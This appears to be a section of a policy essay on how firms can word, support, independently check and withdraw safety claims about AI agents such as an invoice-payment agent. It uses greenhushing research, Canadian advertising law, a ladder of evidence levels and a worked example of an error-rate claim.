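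Environmental advertising offers some evidence of how companies respond to stricter requirements. In 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business using "internationally recognized methodology". According to National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, a coalition of the six largest oil sands producers removed all its environmental claims from its website days before the law received final approval. The Royal Bank of Canada later dropped a $500 billion sustainable-finance commitment and blamed the rules. A lawyer at KPMG Law said the vast majority of companies had removed or significantly revised their disclosures.

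People call this silence *greenhushing*. In a survey of about 1,400 companies by the consultancy South Pole, 58% said they were cutting climate communications because of regulation and scrutiny, according to Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* (2024). Grist reports that the figure was 82% in France, which has laws against greenwashing, and that US companies were among the least likely to go quiet.

But the claims that companies stopped making may have been false. NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* reviews the climate strategies of more than 70 companies and finds no retreat from well-supported claims. Danone, for example, stopped calling individual brands carbon neutral and published more specific targets, such as a 30% cut in methane from fresh milk by 2030. The institute also notes that nobody independently validated the answers to South Pole's survey. Wren Montgomery, who studies greenwashing,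 argues in Corporate Knights that firms that went silent and had done nothing credible "had merely stopped greenwashing". When Canada's government proposed to narrow the law, it told The Narwhal that firms were withholding useful information but couldn't name one that had slowed genuine environmental work.

Studies suggest that both kinds of silence exist. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) covers 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Companies that did more for sustainability disclosed more, up to a point, but the most active ones disclosed less. *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* (2025) examined 300 UK hotels and found that silence was especially common among the less sustainable ones. The researchers also interviewed marketers, who feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices.

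*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* also models why good companies go quiet. The more a company publicizes, the more likely people are to examine it, and they sometimes condemn a good company by mistake. Suppose half of all companies are good, and bad companies are half as likely as good ones to pass an examination. The model predicts that a good company will choose a publicity level of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 if examiners clear 80% of good companies, and 0.14 if they clear 95%. Clearer criteria could therefore reduce silence by preventing some of these mistakes, without lowering the standard of evidence.

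Canada has since tried something similar. In March 2026, according to the law firm Osler, it dropped the "internationally recognized" requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases over claims about business activities, though companies still need adequate evidence. A rule for AI agents could penalize companies for making claims without grounds but spare honest errors, as SB 53's good-faith exception does. A company that had measured its error rate carefully would then have little reason to hide it. These studies didn't cover AI companies, though, and liability isn't the only reason companies stay silent. ECGI's *Staying under the radar* describes US companies dropping terms such as "ESG" under political pressure while still discussing many of the same topics.

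### Missing methods and small firms

Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, noted that Canada's original rule left companies unsure how to support claims about new technologies that had no accepted test method. Agent testing also lacks an accepted method, and Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows how much a tester's choices can affect the results. The eight setups were about equally accurate, yet they gave conflicting answers to 24.3% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. An agent vendor could lower its reported error rate in the same way by leaving out invoices it labels ambiguous.

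This is a good reason for a vendor to disclose its choices, but it doesn't excuse making a claim without evidence. The FTC acted against Workado without waiting for an official benchmark.

Small firms have a stronger complaint. A shop whose agent makes 50 payments a day would need 60 days, or 3,000 payments, without an error to support a claim of "fewer than one in a thousand". The furniture maker's agent makes that many payments in under eight hours. Checking them also takes a larger share of a small firm's staff time.

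Scaling the evidence to the risk helps a little, because the shop can do less damage and may only want to advertise a spending limit. Shops could also share evidence. Hsu and colleagues propose that an independent assessor test a platform's controls once, so that every agent built on the platform can cite the result. The result would cover the platform's limits but not how well each agent does its work, and a fault in the platform would undermine every claim that cites it. The shop would still need longer to support a low error rate. Relaxing the standard wouldn't fix that, because readers would learn less from the shop's number.

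### Do readers notice qualifications?

Careful wording may protect the company more than its readers if people see "safe" and skip the rest. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. The European Union makes investment funds disclose how sustainable they are, in three categories. *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* finds that the rule had little effect on where investors put their money, partly because the disclosures gave them little new or clear information. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025), in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, report that hotel managers often rely on certificates to communicate their environmental efforts, although consumers don't always understand the certificates.

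*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, argues that people interpret status words too broadly, for example taking "accepted" to mean "true". It cites a user study in which the structure of a disclosure affected whether it achieved its purpose. None of this shows which wording works best for AI agents, so a firm should test its own wording on readers.

One simple check on the wording is to read the headline alone and see whether it is still fair. "No wrong payments" fails if the number of invoices tested, 20, appears only in a footnote. "3 wrong payments in the 10,000 we checked" passes because it includes the number checked.

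### Publishing results instead of policing claims

A rival view is that regulators should worry less about wording and get companies to publish their results. Researchers, journalists and competitors could then draw their own conclusions, and no official would have to decide what "safe" means. Luu, Le and colleagues offer some support in *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?* (2025). They studied 2,731 listed US companies from 2007 to 2022 and found a notable reduction in greenwashing after emissions reporting became mandatory.

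The EU fund rules were also mandatory but achieved little. Disclosure probably works best when it gives people new information in a form they can compare. Emissions have a common unit, but agent developers choose their own tests and can leave out bad results, which makes their disclosures hard to compare. A supplier also won't analyze 10,000 payment records, and a vendor that published every fraud that fooled its agent would help fraudsters.

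Still, outsiders can't challenge a claim properly without seeing the results. The two approaches work better together, with a short claim for suppliers and detailed results for anyone who wants to check it. The firm can remove bank details and describe successful frauds only in general terms.

### A ladder from a setting to an error rate

The furniture maker can replace "our invoice agent is safe" with any of these statements. Those lower in the table generally require more evidence.

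| Statement | Evidence | Independent check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We set a $5,000 limit on what our agent can pay without approval." | The dated policy and the payment system's settings | Someone outside the payments team inspects the settings | Whether the limit works |
| "Our payment system holds any payment over $5,000 until an employee approves it." | Attempts to get past the limit | An outside tester repeats the attempts | Invoices that the agent splits into smaller payments; later changes to the system |
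| "Every payment over $5,000 from July to September had an employee's approval before it went out." | The bank's list of transfers, matched with a complete approval log | An accountant gets the list directly from the bank | Smaller payments; whether employees read what they approved |
| "In a test on 3,000 past invoices, our agent made no wrong payments." | All the results, the version tested and how the firm chose the invoices | An outside team picks other invoices and repeats the test | Kinds of invoice and fraud that weren't in the test |
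| "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of our agent's payments in September were wrong." | A random sample of real payments, checked against invoices and bank records | An outsider draws the sample and rechecks part of it | Other months, other versions and other kinds of harm |

A firm may need several of these statements, because a low error rate doesn't show that someone approved the large payments. The five steps don't include "Our agent is safe" because no amount of payment data could establish everything "safe" implies.

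Hsu and colleagues instead grade by who did the testing. At their first level, a bank compiles a profile of its agent from its own documents and settings and may claim only "This is what we believe we have deployed". At the second level, the bank tests the agent itself. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each profile gets a separate level for the agent's autonomy, its setting, its permitted actions and its controls, and the lowest becomes the headline level. Under this rule, the furniture maker couldn't call its agent "independently verified" if an outsider had tested the payment limit but its own staff had counted the errors.

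Under the draft, if the logs show that employees approve everything by reflex, the agent no longer counts as one whose actions people approve, even if its settings require approval.

The ladder combines the FTC's reasonable-basis rule with the four elements of an auditable claim, and no regulator has adopted it. US advertising law doesn't generally require the independent checks in the third column.

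### The full wording of one claim

Suppose the furniture maker wants to make the last statement in the table. It could print this on its supplier page, with invented figures:

> **Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of our invoice agent's payments were wrong in September 2026, by our own count.** We counted payments to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, including any we later recovered. Version 4.2 of the agent paid US suppliers' invoices in English, kept no notes between sessions and couldn't pay more than $5,000 without an employee's approval. We didn't change its model, instructions or tools during the month. Our staff checked 10,000 payments, chosen at random from about 300,000, against the invoices, our verified supplier details and our bank's records, and found 3 wrong payments. To measure how many errors they missed, we planted 100 known errors, and they found 95. After adjusting for missed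 errors, the 95% upper limit is about 0.8 wrong payments per 1,000, or about 245 in the month. We didn't count late payments, wrongly refused invoices or leaks of bank details, and we saw too few attempted frauds to show how well the agent resists them. An independent accounting firm chose the sample and rechecked 500 payments, but it did not test the agent. This claim is valid until October 31, 2026, or until we change the model, instructions, tools or payment limit. Our payments office takes reports of wrong payments and requests for our results.

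With three errors, the 95% upper limit is about 7.75 divided by the 10,000 payments, or 0.078%. Dividing by 0.95 to allow for errors the staff miss gives 0.082%. If the staff catch only 90% of errors, the limit is 0.086%, so the headline claim still holds with some margin. At two minutes a payment, the check would take about 333 hours, or roughly two employees for a month. That seems reasonable for the furniture maker, but a small shop might choose an earlier step on the ladder.

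Similar wording already exists in proposals for technical readers. Hsu and colleagues' sample claim for a coding agent lists what the agent may do, what it may not do and what would invalidate the claim. The section on what the claim doesn't cover is longer than the claim. But "reliable at autonomy tier T2" would mean nothing to a furniture supplier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is "safe" when authorized employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. This limits the conditions under which the claim applies but not the harms it covers, so the furniture maker's version needs a definition of a wrong payment.

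A template can't guarantee useful content. Brandes tested an automatic check on a record format, and it accepted a record whose claim, scope and limits were all empty. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained restrictions under EU law, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Someone who didn't help write the claim should therefore read it and try to find out what would prove it wrong. Zhao's worksheet helps because it has a field for what remains "out of reach" even with every record.

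### When to correct or withdraw it

Safety arguments traditionally assume a fairly stable system that people change deliberately. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI systems can also change through new prompts, tools and models, sometimes too fast for people to update the argument by hand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording in advance how the system can change while the claim is in force. The furniture maker could commit to these responses:

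| Event | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, instructions or tools | Suspend the error rate until a new count supports it | Hsu and colleagues' draft |
| The firm raises the payment limit to $50,000 | Withdraw every statement of the old limit before the change takes effect | For a product on sale, advertising law, because the old statement would be false |
| A payment over $5,000 goes out without approval | Correct the claim that every such payment had approval | The claim's own wording |
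| New evidence weakens the error rate | Recalculate it, and withdraw the claim if the evidence no longer supports it | For a product on sale, the FTC's reasonable-basis rule |
| The claim reaches its end date | Remove it or renew it with new evidence | Hsu and colleagues' draft |

One wrong payment doesn't refute a claimed error rate, so the firm should decide in advance how many would. Suppose it checks another 10,000 payments in October. If five are wrong, the upper limit on that month's error rate rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, and the October data no longer support the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. It would take about 16 wrong payments to show that the rate was probably above that level. With five to 15, the claim might still be true, but the firm should stop using it to describe its current agent.

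A change to an agent can affect some claims and not others. If the vendor replaces the model, a payment limit in ordinary software still works the same way, so a quick retest may be enough. The error rate, however, has to be counted again. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes require a full evaluation. They describe a bank whose agent handles problem payments. When the vendor ships a new model, the change matches an entry on a machine-readable list, and the agent's profile is suspended the same day. The furniture maker can react that quickly only if its contract requires the vendor to announce changes in advance.

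Hsu and colleagues also suggest that a claim could expire automatically unless someone renews it. A forgotten claim would then disappear instead of staying on the website for years. When the firm finds an error, it should publish the correction where suppliers saw the original claim and notify anyone who received that claim directly.
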